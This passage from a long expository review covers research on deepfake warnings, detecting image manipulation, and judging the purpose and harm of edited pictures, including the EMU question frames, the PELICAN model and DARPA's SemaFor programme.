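Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". Someone who knows that the confession is fake has no evidence either way, so 0 is the sensible answer. In the first experiment, the control group averaged −0.40 and the warned group 0.87. The third experiment instead used an AI-generated video that showed a vegan influencer admitting that she had eaten meat.

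Participants also explained their ratings. The table gives the share in each group who judged the person guilty and based this at least partly on the video:

| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Incriminating words covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2 (bribe) | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3 (vegan) | 87.5% | 56.0% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the deepfake raised the share from 10.4 to 86.5 per cent when there was no warning, an increase of 76.1 points. When a correct and prominent warning came before the video, 36.7 points of that increase remained, so the warning removed only about half of the video's influence.

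Disbelief in the warning cannot account for most of the influence the video still had on people who were warned. Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at participants who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 people in the warned group said so, and 53.8 per cent of them still used the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. The shares in the other two experiments were 44.7 and 50.0 per cent. Because these groups were defined by what people came to believe, comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing groups chosen at random.

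A stronger objection is that John Carter and his story were made up, so participants may have answered as if they were being asked about a plot, just as a cinema audience can call a character guilty while knowing that the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested such confusion.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), Spearing, Norgard and colleagues tested a different kind of accusation with two larger groups of 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a politician as the driver. A control group saw no video. A specific warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still rated him as more guilty than the control group did.

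In the second of these experiments, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the unflattering introduction cut the video's effect by only about half. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in their account of an event, so without another suspect they keep using the accusation even after learning that it is fake. A warning might therefore work better if it included an account of what really happened.

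Clark and Lewandowsky were both part of this team, and the politician was again fictional, so the study adds statistical weight without fully answering the objection about made-up stories. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment with real politicians that does more to answer it. Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed genuine or fabricated speeches to more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. One fake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol, and another showed the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants.

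Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinion of both politicians still fell, most of all among people who had supported them. A fact check shown straight afterwards made viewers believe the video even less but did nothing to repair the politician's reputation. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, though, and viewers' wider political views didn't change. Petrova notes that the fake speeches were wildly out of character, which made them easy to doubt. We can't tell from this experiment whether a more plausible fake would do more lasting damage or whether a warning would work better on it.

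All of these studies used video of a person speaking, and an altered photograph may have a weaker or shorter effect. But they show that much of the harm can remain even when viewers read a correct verdict and accept it. Warnings are also easier to miss outside the laboratory; Spearing and colleagues showed theirs alone on the screen for at least five seconds.

Wrongly judging genuine media to be fake also does harm. In their second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky told some people that the genuine video of Carter was a deepfake. The share who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. In the example with a million pictures, the detector with the measured rates wrongly flags 27,300 unaltered ones. If the platform put a warning on each, it would weaken some true evidence.

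### When an alteration flag helps with ranking

Defenders of detection can fairly reply that nobody has to treat a flag as a verdict on harm. Moderators can't look at every image, and a flag could help them decide which to look at first. Even a weak clue is worth having if it takes almost no effort to produce.

The worked example partly supports this. Moderators who have time to review 10,000 of the million pictures can expect to find 15 harmful ones if they choose at random from all the pictures, 20 if they choose at random from the perfect detector's flags, and 19 if they choose at random from the flags of the detector with the measured rates. The gain of four or five pictures may justify running a cheap detector, though not relying on it.

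Ranking by the flag can also push harmful pictures down the queue. It helps only when harm is more common among edited pictures than among unaltered ones. With 900 harmful out-of-context images among 700,000 unaltered pictures, the two rates are equal when about 386 of the 300,000 edited pictures are harmful. Below that number, putting edited pictures first would delay the review of harmful ones. This could happen after a disaster, when people repost old photographs as new while others keep posting filtered selfies as usual.

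The flag is much more useful where editing is rare and usually has a bad purpose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insurer receives 10,000 photographs, of which 300 are edited, and 150 of those edits exaggerate or invent damage. Another 50 are unaltered but show damage from an earlier accident. In all, 200 photographs, or 2 per cent, support a false claim.

| | Chosen at random | Detector with the measured rates | Perfect detector |
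|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to review | 559 | 559 | 300 |
| False claims found | 11 | 92 | 150 |
| Precision | 2% | 16% | 50% |

For the insurer, a flag from the imperfect detector makes a claim about eight times as likely to be false, and a perfect detector would triple the precision. Most of the insurer's flags are false alarms on unaltered photographs, and a better detector would raise fewer of these. On the general platform, most flags fell on harmless edits, which a better detector would still have to flag. Whether it is worth spending money on accuracy therefore depends on which kind of unwanted flag is more common. Even with a perfect detector, the insurer would miss the 50 old photographs and would need to check dates or earlier claims to find them.

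A platform can create similar conditions by narrowing the queue before it uses the detector. It might first select posts that offer a photograph as proof of something, such as a crime or a damaged product. This would exclude most holiday pictures and selfies, and an edit to one of the remaining pictures would be more likely to matter. The platform could also start with reports from people who say a picture of them is fake. In both cases, much of the improvement comes from information about the post that the detector doesn't use.

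Moderators should be careful about ranking pictures by the detector's score. A high score means the detector found strong signs of alteration, but it is a poor measure of how much the alteration matters. A heavily filtered selfie could score 0.99 and rank above a street scene that scores 0.6 because one warning sign was removed. A platform can test whether the score predicts harm by having people judge a random sample of pictures, including some that the detector passed, and comparing how common harm is at each score level. If harm is no more common at high scores than at low ones, the platform should leave the score out of its ranking.

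## Working out what an edit implies

A moderator who learns that someone altered a picture still has to work out what the alteration would lead viewers to believe. The most direct method is to find the source image, line up the two versions, list the visible changes, and ask what a viewer would now conclude, about whom, and with what effect.

### Comparing a picture with its source

In September 2025 a Facebook page posted a photograph of the actress Sydney Sweeney in a T-shirt of Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group. Miller (2025), in *Photo Of Sydney Sweeney In A Turning Point Shirt Is Fake*, traced it to a picture a paparazzo had taken three months earlier. Sweeney's face and pose, the pavement in front of her and the photographers behind her all matched, but the shirt was different.

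Fact-checkers usually find a source with a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online. Dufour and colleagues explain that this often works for plain photographs. With a collage or screenshot, the fact-checker may first have to cut out the pictures inside it or search for its text. Matching details show that two pictures have a common origin, but not which version came first. The earlier upload is usually the source, although a forger who starts from a private photograph can publish the altered version before anyone has seen the original.

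The two versions need to be lined up before they are compared, because even a slight crop or resize shifts every pixel. Instruction-based editors make the comparison harder because they regenerate the whole picture and leave small differences everywhere. Nguyen and colleagues isolated the real changes in their training pairs by measuring differences in colour, structure and overall appearance, the last with a neural network, and keeping only those above a threshold. Human reviewers rated 84.5 per cent of the resulting masks as at least partly acceptable, but only 69 per cent for small local edits, so a moderator should look at both pictures as well as the mask.

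The list of changes should contain only what anyone can see, such as "she is now wearing a Turning Point shirt", and not inferences such as "someone made her look conservative". *VIXEN* (2024) describes a model that writes a short summary of the differences between two images. Such a model could work alongside systems that match a circulating picture to its original in a database using perceptual hashes, which are short codes that, unlike the hash in a C2PA record, change little when someone resizes or recompresses the file.

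To find what an edit implies, the moderator can write down what a viewer who believed the altered picture would conclude from it, then cross out anything they would also conclude from the original. Both versions show that photographers caught Sweeney on a pavement, but only the altered one suggests that she supports Turning Point. The moderator then has to compare what remains with the facts, because some edits make a picture more accurate. For example, correcting the skin tone of a relative who looked too pale in a family photo gives viewers a more accurate idea of what the person looks like.

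### Five questions about an edit

Da and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a fixed set of questions, which they call Edited Media Understanding Frames (EMU). Each frame covers one aspect of an edit. The published version from 2021 has five:

| Frame | Question | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Physical change | What changed in this image edit? | None |
| Intent | Why would someone create this edit? | Harmful or harmless |
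| Implication | How might this edit be used to mislead? | Harmful or harmless |
| Mental state of a subject | How might this image edit make the subject feel? | Negative or positive |
| Effect on a subject | How could this edit mislead public perception of the subject? | Negative or positive |

A subject is a person who matters to the edit, rather than someone in the background. If the picture has two subjects, the last two questions apply to each separately.

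A full answer has a label giving the overall judgement, a one-sentence response explaining it, and a rationale giving the evidence after the word "because". The question about physical change needs only a response. Da and colleagues require a rationale so that a model can't answer with just a guess such as "would be harmful".

The questions came from asking people to explain edits in their own words and grouping the explanations into categories. They therefore reflect what people notice without prompting and may not cover every kind of harm. Every picture in the collection had to contain at least one person, and the last two questions concern only people in the picture. The fire-safety photograph with the two vehicles edited out has no person to whom those two questions could apply. Its victims would be the people who live or work near the hazard, and an answer about them would have to come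 under implication.

The question about mental state is the only one of the four about purpose and consequences that fully covers the harm to the women whom Grok users digitally undressed in photographs, because their distress didn't depend on anyone believing the pictures.

The implication question is worded less well. Almost any edit could help to mislead someone, so asking how it might do so encourages people to invent a scenario. In the 2020 version, Da and colleagues asked more neutrally what the potential implications were. They asked separately how the edit might mislead viewers if someone portrayed it as real news. That wording makes the condition explicit, and annotators could skip the question when it didn't apply. Only 8.9 per cent of the answers were to this question, compared with 21.5 per cent for the question about intent, which suggests that many of the edits had no obvious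 use as false news.

### A man in a room full of drugs

One example in the 2021 paper is a photograph of a man, "Subject 1", whom someone has edited into a room full of illegal drugs. The answers are as follows, lightly reworded:

| Frame | Label | Response | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical change | None | He is now in a room full of illegal drugs | None |
| Intent | Harmful | To show him doing something illegal | He appears next to illegal substances |
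| Implication | Harmful | To frame him as a member of a drug cartel | He is next to a massive amount of drugs |
| Mental state | Negative | He would be angry | He would not want people to see him in front of drugs |
| Effect | Negative | He seems like a dishonest leader | The edit shows him in charge of illegal drugs |

A forgery detector with good localisation could mark the new background, which covers the first row. The other rows depend on knowledge from outside the image. Someone has to recognise the packages as drugs and know that ordinary people don't stand beside such quantities. They also have to know that the man is a leader to see that the edit implies he is a dishonest one.

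Changing who the man is can reverse the answers. If he were a police chief, viewers might think the picture shows a successful raid and think better of him. If he were an actor, they might take it for a scene from a film. The physical change would be the same in all three cases. The rationales in the table wouldn't help distinguish the cases either, because most only mention that the man is near drugs. A moderator would need a fuller rationale, such as "because he is a politician and nothing in the picture suggests a police operation".

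### What the contest entries can teach

Da and colleagues took their edits from r/photoshopbattles, a Reddit forum where one member posts a photograph and others compete to make the best altered version. They searched more than 100,000 posts for over 100 terms describing people who often appear there, which produced about 20,000 pairs of source and edited images. They kept pairs in which a program found at least one person, and collected answers for about 8,000 of them.

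Three paid annotators worked on each pair. They chose up to three main subjects, described the physical change, assigned the labels and wrote out their answers. Each pair took 10 to 15 minutes, longer than it takes to run a forgery detector. The published collection contains 56,000 annotations, up from 48,000 in the 2020 version.

The final label is the majority choice of the three annotators. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.67. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

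κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.67 means they agreed about 84 per cent of the time. That is respectable for such a subjective task, but it still leaves a fair number of pairs on which one annotator in three disagreed. Kappa also measures agreement only on the labels, and two people can both choose "harmful" with quite different harms in mind.

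Contest entries are useful because they often refer to politics or popular culture, so the edit changes what the picture means as well as how it looks. Several people may also alter the same source photograph, so researchers can test whether a model gives different answers when the meaning differs.

Their drawback is that people made them as jokes. Apart from common words such as "him", "fun" was the most frequent word in the answers about intent. "Confused" and "amused" were the most frequent in answers about how the subject would feel, though few victims of a serious forgery would be amused. Da and colleagues caution that they did not develop the collection to train models to classify social media posts as misinformation. The collection is better evidence that people can answer such questions consistently than that their answers would apply to pictures made to deceive.

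### When a joke becomes news

The drug-room picture has the intent label "harmful", but it comes from a forum whose members alter photographs for fun and vote on the results. The person who made it probably wanted to amuse the other members. The label therefore makes sense only as a description of the purpose the picture would serve if someone published it in earnest.

The difference between intent and implication becomes clearer if the same file appears in several places. In these invented cases the man is a politician:

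| Who posts it and how | Likely intent | What viewers would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the contest forum, as an entry | To amuse | Nothing about the man's conduct |
| A satirical site, with an absurd headline | To mock his drug policy | That the site thinks his policy is foolish |
| An opponent, as a "leaked photo" before an election | To damage him | That he works with drug traffickers |
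| A voter who believes the leak and passes it on | To warn friends | That he works with drug traffickers |

The image in every row has the same pixels, so a forgery detector would give the same result for each. The opponent and the voter have very different intentions, but their posts have the same implication and could do the same damage. A system that acted only on the poster's bad intent would leave the voter's post up, and one that judged the picture by its maker's intent would leave up all four posts.

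Images made for photo-editing contests sometimes circulate later as real photographs. Dubawa's *No, viral photo of a ‘rare’ shark is not real* examined a picture of a huge shark out of the water that Facebook users had admired as a rare photograph. A reverse image search returned more than 1,500 results and led to an entry posted on r/photoshopbattles three years earlier. The fact-checkers also ran a pixel-level check, which found signs of repeated editing and saving. The forum post was much stronger evidence because it showed where the picture came from and that its maker had never presented it as real. Mistaking this picture for a real photograph was unlikely to harm anyone.

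Sometimes even the original purpose is uncertain. Full Fact's *Image showing new Pope with rappers is altered* is about a black-and-white photograph in which someone had inserted the future Pope Leo XIV among a group of young men in Chicago. Full Fact thought it might be a joke but found that some users seemed to believe it was real. It could correct that belief without determining whether the maker had been joking.

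Satirical news has the same problem. *A Multi-Modal Method for Satire Detection using Textual and Visual Cues* (2020) notes that readers often mistake satirical articles for real ones, with consequences indistinguishable from those of fake news. Some of these articles include altered photographs. A satirical site's name and headline can warn readers that a picture is a joke, but both are lost when someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere.

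### Two altered photographs

On 10 March 2024 Kensington Palace published a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. She had not appeared in public since Christmas, and rumours had spread about her recovery from abdominal surgery. According to PBS's *Kate, Princess of Wales, apologizes for editing family photo* (2024), the palace meant the picture to calm the speculation. Within hours the Associated Press (AP) told its clients to stop using it because it appeared manipulated, and other news agencies soon withdrew it too. Catherine apologised the next day, saying she sometimes experimented with editing.

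For *Princess Kate's altered photo*, Putterman (2024) asked forensic specialists what had changed. Part of Princess Charlotte's sleeve was missing, other sleeve and zip details did not line up, and one of Catherine's hands was blurred although her face was sharp. Cole Whitecotton of the University of Colorado Denver thought someone had combined several photographs, a common way of getting the best view of each person. He saw no "particularly malicious edits".

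A viewer who believed the picture would conclude that Catherine had recently been well enough to pose with her children. The palace said that her husband, Prince William, had taken it that week and that she had made minor adjustments. If so, that conclusion was true, and the edits misled viewers only about whether everyone had smiled at the same moment. But Mounir Ibrahim, of the image-verification company Truepic, thought that pieces of an old image might have been reused. If Catherine had come from an older photograph, the picture would have given no evidence of her recent health. The specialists had no source image to compare it with, and they couldn't tell from a faulty sleeve whether an older photograph had been used.

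The other photograph shows the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, described earlier, and in this case the original was available. The Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* (2026), an AP fact check, reports that the original was posted at 10:21 a.m. on 22 January 2026 and the White House version at 10:54 a.m. In both pictures, a badge worn by the person behind Levy Armstrong and the lights shining through a curtain were in the same positions. The pictures therefore came from the same moment, so she could not have started crying between two photographs.

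The tears are an obvious change, but the darkening of her skin reported in EFF's *Beware* (2026) is harder to establish. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) more cautiously describes her face as appearing darker. A moderator could check whether the badge, the curtain and the other person had darkened by the same amount. If they had, her skin might look darker because the whole picture was darkened.

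The answers for the two photographs can be set side by side:

| | Family portrait | Arrest photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pixel-level verdict | Edited | Edited |
| Physical change | Probably parts of several photographs combined | A calm face made to sob, and apparently darkened |
| Plausible intent | To show everyone at their best and reassure the public | To mock Levy Armstrong or make her look defeated |
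| Implication | Little that is false, if the palace's account is right | That she broke down when agents arrested her |
| Mental state of the subject | Content with the edit, since she made it | Probably humiliated or angry |
| Effect on the subject | Slight until people noticed the edit, which then fed the rumours | She seems weak, frightened or perhaps guilty |

The Courier's fact check labelled the family portrait "Digitally altered". That label is accurate, but it would be equally accurate for the arrest photograph. Nguyen and colleagues rate severity from 0 to 3, assuming that viewers believe the picture. A 0 means no obvious negative impact, and a 2 means a potentially substantive effect on how people judge a person, event or record. The arrest photograph would plausibly get a 2, and the family portrait a 0 if the palace's account is right.

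A moderator can be confident that almost anyone who believed the arrest photograph would think Levy Armstrong had wept, but should be more tentative about any further conclusions. Fewer people would think her guilty of something. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer interviewed for The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), said that she looked "weak and scared" and that some people might interpret this as guilt. Others might feel sorry for her or suspect that the agents had treated her badly. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, doubted that a judge would impose any meaningful sanction over the picture and considered the prosecution itself the real outrage.

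The White House had also added text calling her a "far-left agitator" and accusing her of "orchestrating church riots". These accusations would need checking even if the White House had not altered her face.

AP withdrew the family portrait mainly because it had been edited, not because of what the edits implied. The agency said there was no suggestion that the picture was fake, but its rules forbid altering photographs beyond minor adjustments and ban even the removal of red-eye. A news agency's clients rely on its pictures without checking each one, so a strict rule is easier to trust than hundreds of separate judgements about harmless edits. An editor who applies such a rule can reject a picture on reliable evidence that it was edited.

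### Unknown motives

Critics of this approach can object that nobody can see intent in a picture, and the dispute over whether the arrest photograph was a meme supports them.

Since Nguyen and colleagues ask only for a plausible use, their reviewers could choose one main purpose from seven:

- improving a picture's appearance
- commercial use
- protecting privacy
- misinformation
- tampering with documents or text
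- changing who someone appears to be
- humour

Two reviewers judged the purpose and severity of each of 200 edits. They agreed on purpose for 79 per cent of the edits, with a kappa of 0.63, and on severity for 75.5 per cent. About one in eight purpose ratings and one in nine severity ratings were "cannot determine".

This shows that people can often agree on a plausible use, although the agreement may be somewhat inflated because both reviewers could see assessments by AI models while they worked. Their agreement also doesn't establish why the person made the edit. These edits came from a collection created for training image editors, so nobody had made them to mislead the public, protect privacy or sell anything.

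Judging plausible use without context can also exaggerate the danger. The AI-written labels in the training data classify an edit that removes a speedboat and its wake from a lake as misinformation with a severity of 2. That would be reasonable if the picture were evidence in a dispute about boats on the lake, but a photographer who wanted a peaceful view would make the same edit. To guard against this, the instructions for the human reviewers require more than a hypothetical harmful scenario for a high rating.

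### Missing sources

The comparison also fails if nobody can find the source image, which is why Nguyen and colleagues designed their task around the edited picture alone. The source may never have been online, as when someone alters their own photograph before submitting it to an inspector. A reverse image search can also miss the source if the editor heavily cropped or flipped it.

Other records of the same event can sometimes take the place of the original photograph. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was present at the arrest, said that she had been calm, and her husband had filmed it. Fortune (2026) reports that she released her own video the day after the White House post. This evidence would have contradicted the tears even if the original photograph had never appeared. It wouldn't have shown which pixels had changed, but a moderator doesn't need to know that to assess what the edit implies.

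If there is no such record, the moderator can work through the possible sources. For the family portrait, these included several photographs from one session and a mix of new and old photographs. The missing original hardly matters if every likely source leads to the same conclusion. When they lead to different conclusions, as they did here, the moderator can say that the picture was edited but not what the edit implies. The moderator can also ask whoever posted it for the unedited file.

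### Satire, setting and culture

People judge the same edit differently depending on where it appears. In *Assessing the Impact of Image Manipulation on Users’ Perceptions of Deception*, Conotter, Dang-Nguyen and colleagues (2014) give the example of an altered picture of a business summit, which might be unfair in a newspaper but acceptable in an advertisement. They showed 275 pairs of original and altered images to 553 online workers. The workers imagined using the altered version as a photographer, blogger, journalist, advertiser or someone else, and rated how honest that use would be.

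The workers considered most uses fairly honest. In 26 per cent of answers they said the image did not distort reality, and in 36 per cent they said it only made things prettier. Pictures whose meaning someone had changed with advanced editing accounted for 49 per cent of the answers that described serious distortion or manipulation of people's feelings or opinions, although they made up only 29 per cent of the collection. But 15 per cent of those answers concerned pictures with only global adjustments, such as higher contrast.

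The larger the difference workers saw between two versions of an image, the larger the difference in honesty they tended to report, with a strong correlation of 0.78. The amount of visible change is therefore a useful clue to how deceptive people will find an edit. But judging that amount requires the source image, and a forgery detector's score doesn't measure it.

The experiment is weaker evidence about setting. Workers who imagined being photographers saw less dishonesty than the others, but they had chosen the role themselves after seeing the pictures. Conotter and colleagues suspect that people picked that role when the two versions looked alike. Assigning roles at random would have separated the effect of the role from that of the picture.

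Viewers also need cultural knowledge to see what a picture implies. Dufour and colleagues found that false claims about images often rely on hints that only a particular audience would understand. They used raters in India and the United States and tried to give each group fact checks from its own country. The EMU annotators probably lived mostly in the United States, so their labels are a poor guide to how people in Lagos or Jakarta would interpret an edit. A majority vote may not fix this, because annotators who lack the same cultural knowledge can agree on a wrong answer.

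A longer list of questions may help people notice more. *Multiverse Through Deepfakes* (2025) used an AI model to compare original and altered images on six points, including whether the edit changed the power dynamics or relationships between people. Da and colleagues have no separate question about this. Such a question suits the arrest photograph well, because the edit makes a composed woman beside an officer look as if the officer has overpowered her. But extra questions can't supply missing knowledge, so a moderator who doesn't know a local gesture will still overlook it.

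### Checking the claim instead of the edit

A moderator can also check what the post claims without considering whether the image was edited. The first step is to write the claim as a sentence that could be true or false. In its fact check of the arrest photograph, AP took the claim to be that the image showed Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Videos and witnesses could disprove that claim even if the picture had been an unaltered photograph of her crying on another day.

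Dufour and colleagues' categories of false context make a practical checklist. Their raters recorded whether a claim was wrong about a picture's date, its location, the identity of a person or object, or the circumstances of the event. About 40 per cent of the false contexts, such as a fan's artwork presented as a genuine film still, fitted none of these categories, so the checklist should also cover who made the picture and what important facts the post leaves out. An edit matters only if it supports the false claim, so a brightened sky is irrelevant when the false claim is about the photograph's date.

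*MMMMM* (2026) similarly separates edited images from false claims about an image's content or context. It also has categories for satirical sources, sources that impersonate others, and posts that wrongly deny that a genuine image is real. A moderator who asks only whether an image is edited cannot record these denials, even though they are false claims about editing.

Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *MIC*, tried to automate one part of claim checking. They collected 4,406 news photographs with their captions and had an AI editor change one detail in a copy of each, so that it no longer fitted the caption. The changes fell into nine types, including clothing, flags, street signs, architecture and vegetation. For example, the editor might replace a street sign in a picture from Paris with one in Italian. The researchers then trained a model to decide whether a picture fits its caption.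 If it doesn't, the model also has to give the type of conflict, describe the visible evidence and explain the knowledge that makes it a conflict. The description and explanation resemble the response and rationale in EMU, but the model needs no source image.

The model's high scores, about 95 out of 100 on familiar replacements and 90 on unfamiliar ones, should be treated with some caution, because every picture that conflicted with its caption came from an AI editor and every picture that fitted was authentic. The model could have learned partly to recognise the editor's trace, as the forgery detectors did in the tests on Nano-Banana. It did identify the correct type of conflict for 79 to 90 per cent of the conflicting pictures, which suggests that it also used their content. A fairer test would use captioned pictures that an AI editor had regenerated without changing any important detail,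 since these would still fit their captions.

An image can also fit its caption without being true. People often cry when they are arrested, so the altered photograph of Levy Armstrong fits a caption about her arrest, and only evidence from outside the picture shows that she didn't cry. Outside evidence is also needed for the photograph of the undamaged town taken before a disaster, because a town that escaped damage would look the same.

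Some harmful edits, including Grok's pictures of undressed women, contain no claim worth checking. Darkening a person's face can prompt prejudice even in viewers who form no false belief about the person's skin color. For edits like these, asking how the edit affects the subject's feelings and reputation is more useful than judging whether it is true or false.

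## Asking a model to judge purpose and harm

People take so long to answer the EMU questions that no platform could have them do it for every post. A model could take over much of the work if its answers were reliable. Researchers have been building such models since about 2019. The models catch many obviously misleading pictures, but they do much worse on subtle changes and on kinds of edits they weren't trained on.

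### From detecting fakes to scoring malice

In 2019 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced the Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) programme. In DARPA's *Uncovering the Who, Why, and How Behind Manipulated Media* (2019), programme manager Matt Turek pointed out that film studios had used computer-generated images for years and that "not all media manipulations have the same real-world impact". SemaFor therefore aimed to develop detection algorithms to find generated or manipulated media, attribution algorithms to check whether an item came from its claimed source, and characterisation algorithms to judge whether someone had falsified it for malicious purposes.

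In *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, a briefing for possible contractors, Turek (2019) wrote that no system could yet automatically characterise intent or impact. The briefing defined malicious intent as falsifying media to create "a negative real-world reaction", for example by changing a story so that it polarises readers and spreads further.

The briefing's worked example was an invented news story about a "vast, violent group" protesting outside the US Capitol on a rainy day. In the accompanying audio, a speaker thanked a cheering crowd for coming out on a "beautiful spring day". The briefing classed the story as malicious because its details conflicted with the other media, nothing supported the word "violent", and the story did not seem to come from the news agency named on it.

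Conflicts between the text, pictures and sound are better signs of falsehood than of malice. A careless reporter who confused two protests could produce most of them, while a skilled forger could make all three agree. But a program can look for conflicts without knowing anyone's motive, so this version of "intent" is at least possible to test.

Turek set targets for ranking media by "degrees of malice", with an accuracy of 70 per cent in the first phase, 80 in the second and 85 in the third. The only comparison was with sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative and is much easier because the tone is in the text itself.

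DARPA (2021) named research teams led by the company Kitware, Purdue University, the research institute SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley. *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace* reports strengths and vulnerabilities found in 111 evaluation tasks that drew on the programme. The programme ended in September 2024. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) describes how the agency passed its tools to the US government and industry, but gives no accuracy figures for judging malice.

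A public competition, AI FORCE, continues part of the work with a much narrower task. According to DARPA's *SemaFor*, entrants have to separate fully AI-generated images from authentic ones, and "authentic" includes photographs altered without AI. An entrant could get a perfect score without considering malice. If a campaign darkened an opponent's face in ordinary photo software, the correct answer would be "authentic".

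### PELICAN and the missing source image

Da and colleagues built a model called PELICAN to answer the EMU questions. It received the source image, the edited image, a question and boxes around the main people. It also received boxes that annotators had drawn around whatever the editor had added or altered, so it did not have to find the edit itself.

To help the model focus on the right parts of the image, a program ranked the regions by likely importance. It started with the person the question was about, linked that region to others that overlapped it, contained another main person or had the same kind of edit, and then continued outwards from those. If someone had edited a gun into that person's hand, the gun would overlap the person and so rank near the top.

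In the 2020 preprint, Da and colleagues reported that PELICAN chose the correct label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", 55.4 per cent of the time, compared with 89.1 per cent for people. Half of the test answers had the negative label, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In the version published in 2021, raters judged 48.2 per cent of PELICAN's written answers accurate, compared with 95.2 per cent of answers written by people. PELICAN's figure in the preprint was about 40 per cent.

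The published results also differ by question:

| Question | Answers rated accurate | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Physical change | 60.5% | No label |
| Implication | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Intent | 43.0% | 55.2% |
| Mental state of a subject | 42.5% | 54.6% |
| Effect on a subject | 41.1% | 53.7% |

PELICAN did better on implication than on intent, which fits the earlier argument that a moderator should start with implication. But even with the boxes, it described the physical change accurately only 60.5 per cent of the time, so many of its errors about purpose may have started with a misunderstanding of the scene. In one example, an editor added a woman to the scene of a car accident. An annotator wrote that the edit made her look like an incompetent driver, while PELICAN described her as a survivor whose friends were carrying her out of a hole.

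Removing the source image made almost no difference. The share of correct labels fell by 0.05 percentage points, and the share of accurate answers fell from 48.2 to 47.5 per cent. Da and colleagues suggested that PELICAN could therefore work on social media posts, where only the edited picture is available.

A less encouraging explanation is that PELICAN hardly compared the two pictures. It could have learned that guns and drugs usually go with the label "harmful", whether or not the editor had added them. It would then label a photograph of a soldier with a rifle "harmful" even if someone had only brightened the sky.

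The annotators' boxes also remained when the source image was removed, and they supplied much of the information that a comparison would have given. When Da and colleagues kept the source image but left the boxes out of the ranking, the share of accurate answers fell to 40.1 per cent. They also trained a version that received only the edited image and had to infer what had changed. Raters judged 25.5 per cent of its answers accurate. This version's input is the closest to what a moderator would have, and its low accuracy shows that the missing information matters.

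Even these weak answers may have helped people. In an initial study, annotators read the answers and then classified edits as disinformation or not. They called the answers helpful 71.5 per cent of the time, and their accuracy rose from 89.1 to 95.2 per cent. Since three-quarters of the answers were inaccurate, they may have helped by prompting people to look more carefully. Showing another group answers written for a different picture would test this.

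PELICAN had about 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Later vision-language models have billions, so PELICAN's scores are a poor guide to what such models can do now.

### Measuring how much the meaning changed

If the source image is available, a program can measure how far an edit changed what the picture shows, without judging anyone's purpose. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantically Impactful Image Manipulation Dataset*, call this the edit's semantic significance. Their dataset contains 1,000 manipulations annotated by hand and another 500,000 produced automatically. They tested whether detectors could find the edits and proposed ranking the edits by significance.

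One method has a language model describe the picture before and after the edit, then measures how similar the two descriptions are. If "a street of shops" becomes "a street with a burning building", the similarity drops and the edit counts as significant.

Comparing a model's descriptions of two images works best when the change is large and dramatic. In examples from the supplement to *A Semantically Impactful Image Manipulation Dataset*, ChatGPT's descriptions mentioned a burning building and a flooded street but left out a swapped sign and a broken window. Those two edits covered less of the picture and did not change the mood of the scene. The descriptions also contained errors, such as describing cars as driving through a flood when they were on a dry part of the street. Such errors can make two descriptions differ for reasons unrelated to the edit.

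A program that relied on general descriptions could miss the removal of a warning sign and give a high score to an edit that turned summer into winter. Asking specifically about signs, damage, faces and writing might catch more small changes, but someone would first have to decide which details matter.

Pal, Kruk and colleagues graded each edit in their Semi-Truths collection as small, medium or large by the area it covered, and separately by how much it changed the image's meaning. Researchers could check whether a measure responds to more than size by testing it on edits that cover similar areas but change the meaning by different amounts.

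*Exploring Saliency Bias in Manipulation Detection* (2024) instead used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to estimate how much a manipulation changed a picture's meaning. It also found that manipulations in eye-catching parts of a picture were easier to detect. Both a viewer and an automatic description could therefore miss a small edit in an inconspicuous place.

Even a perfect measure of how much an edit changes an image's meaning would not measure harm. Replacing a cake with a fruit salad completely changes the description of a restaurant table. Adding tears to the photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest might change only one word of its description, but that edit misrepresented a real person at a public event.

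### Predicting purpose on familiar and unfamiliar edits

Nguyen and colleagues tried to predict purpose and harm from the edited picture alone. Their model had to choose among the seven purposes listed earlier, such as misinformation, humour or improving a picture's appearance, and rate the severity of harm from 0 to 3. A 1 means a mild misrepresentation that someone might rely on, and a 3 means the edit could cause real harm, for example as fabricated evidence of an accident.

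Two larger models from different companies wrote the training labels. They received the source image and the edit, but not the instruction given to the editor. When Nguyen and colleagues included the instructions, which were all politely worded, the labelling models tended to label every edit benign. For example, "Please remove the sign" sounds harmless even if the sign warns of a cliff.

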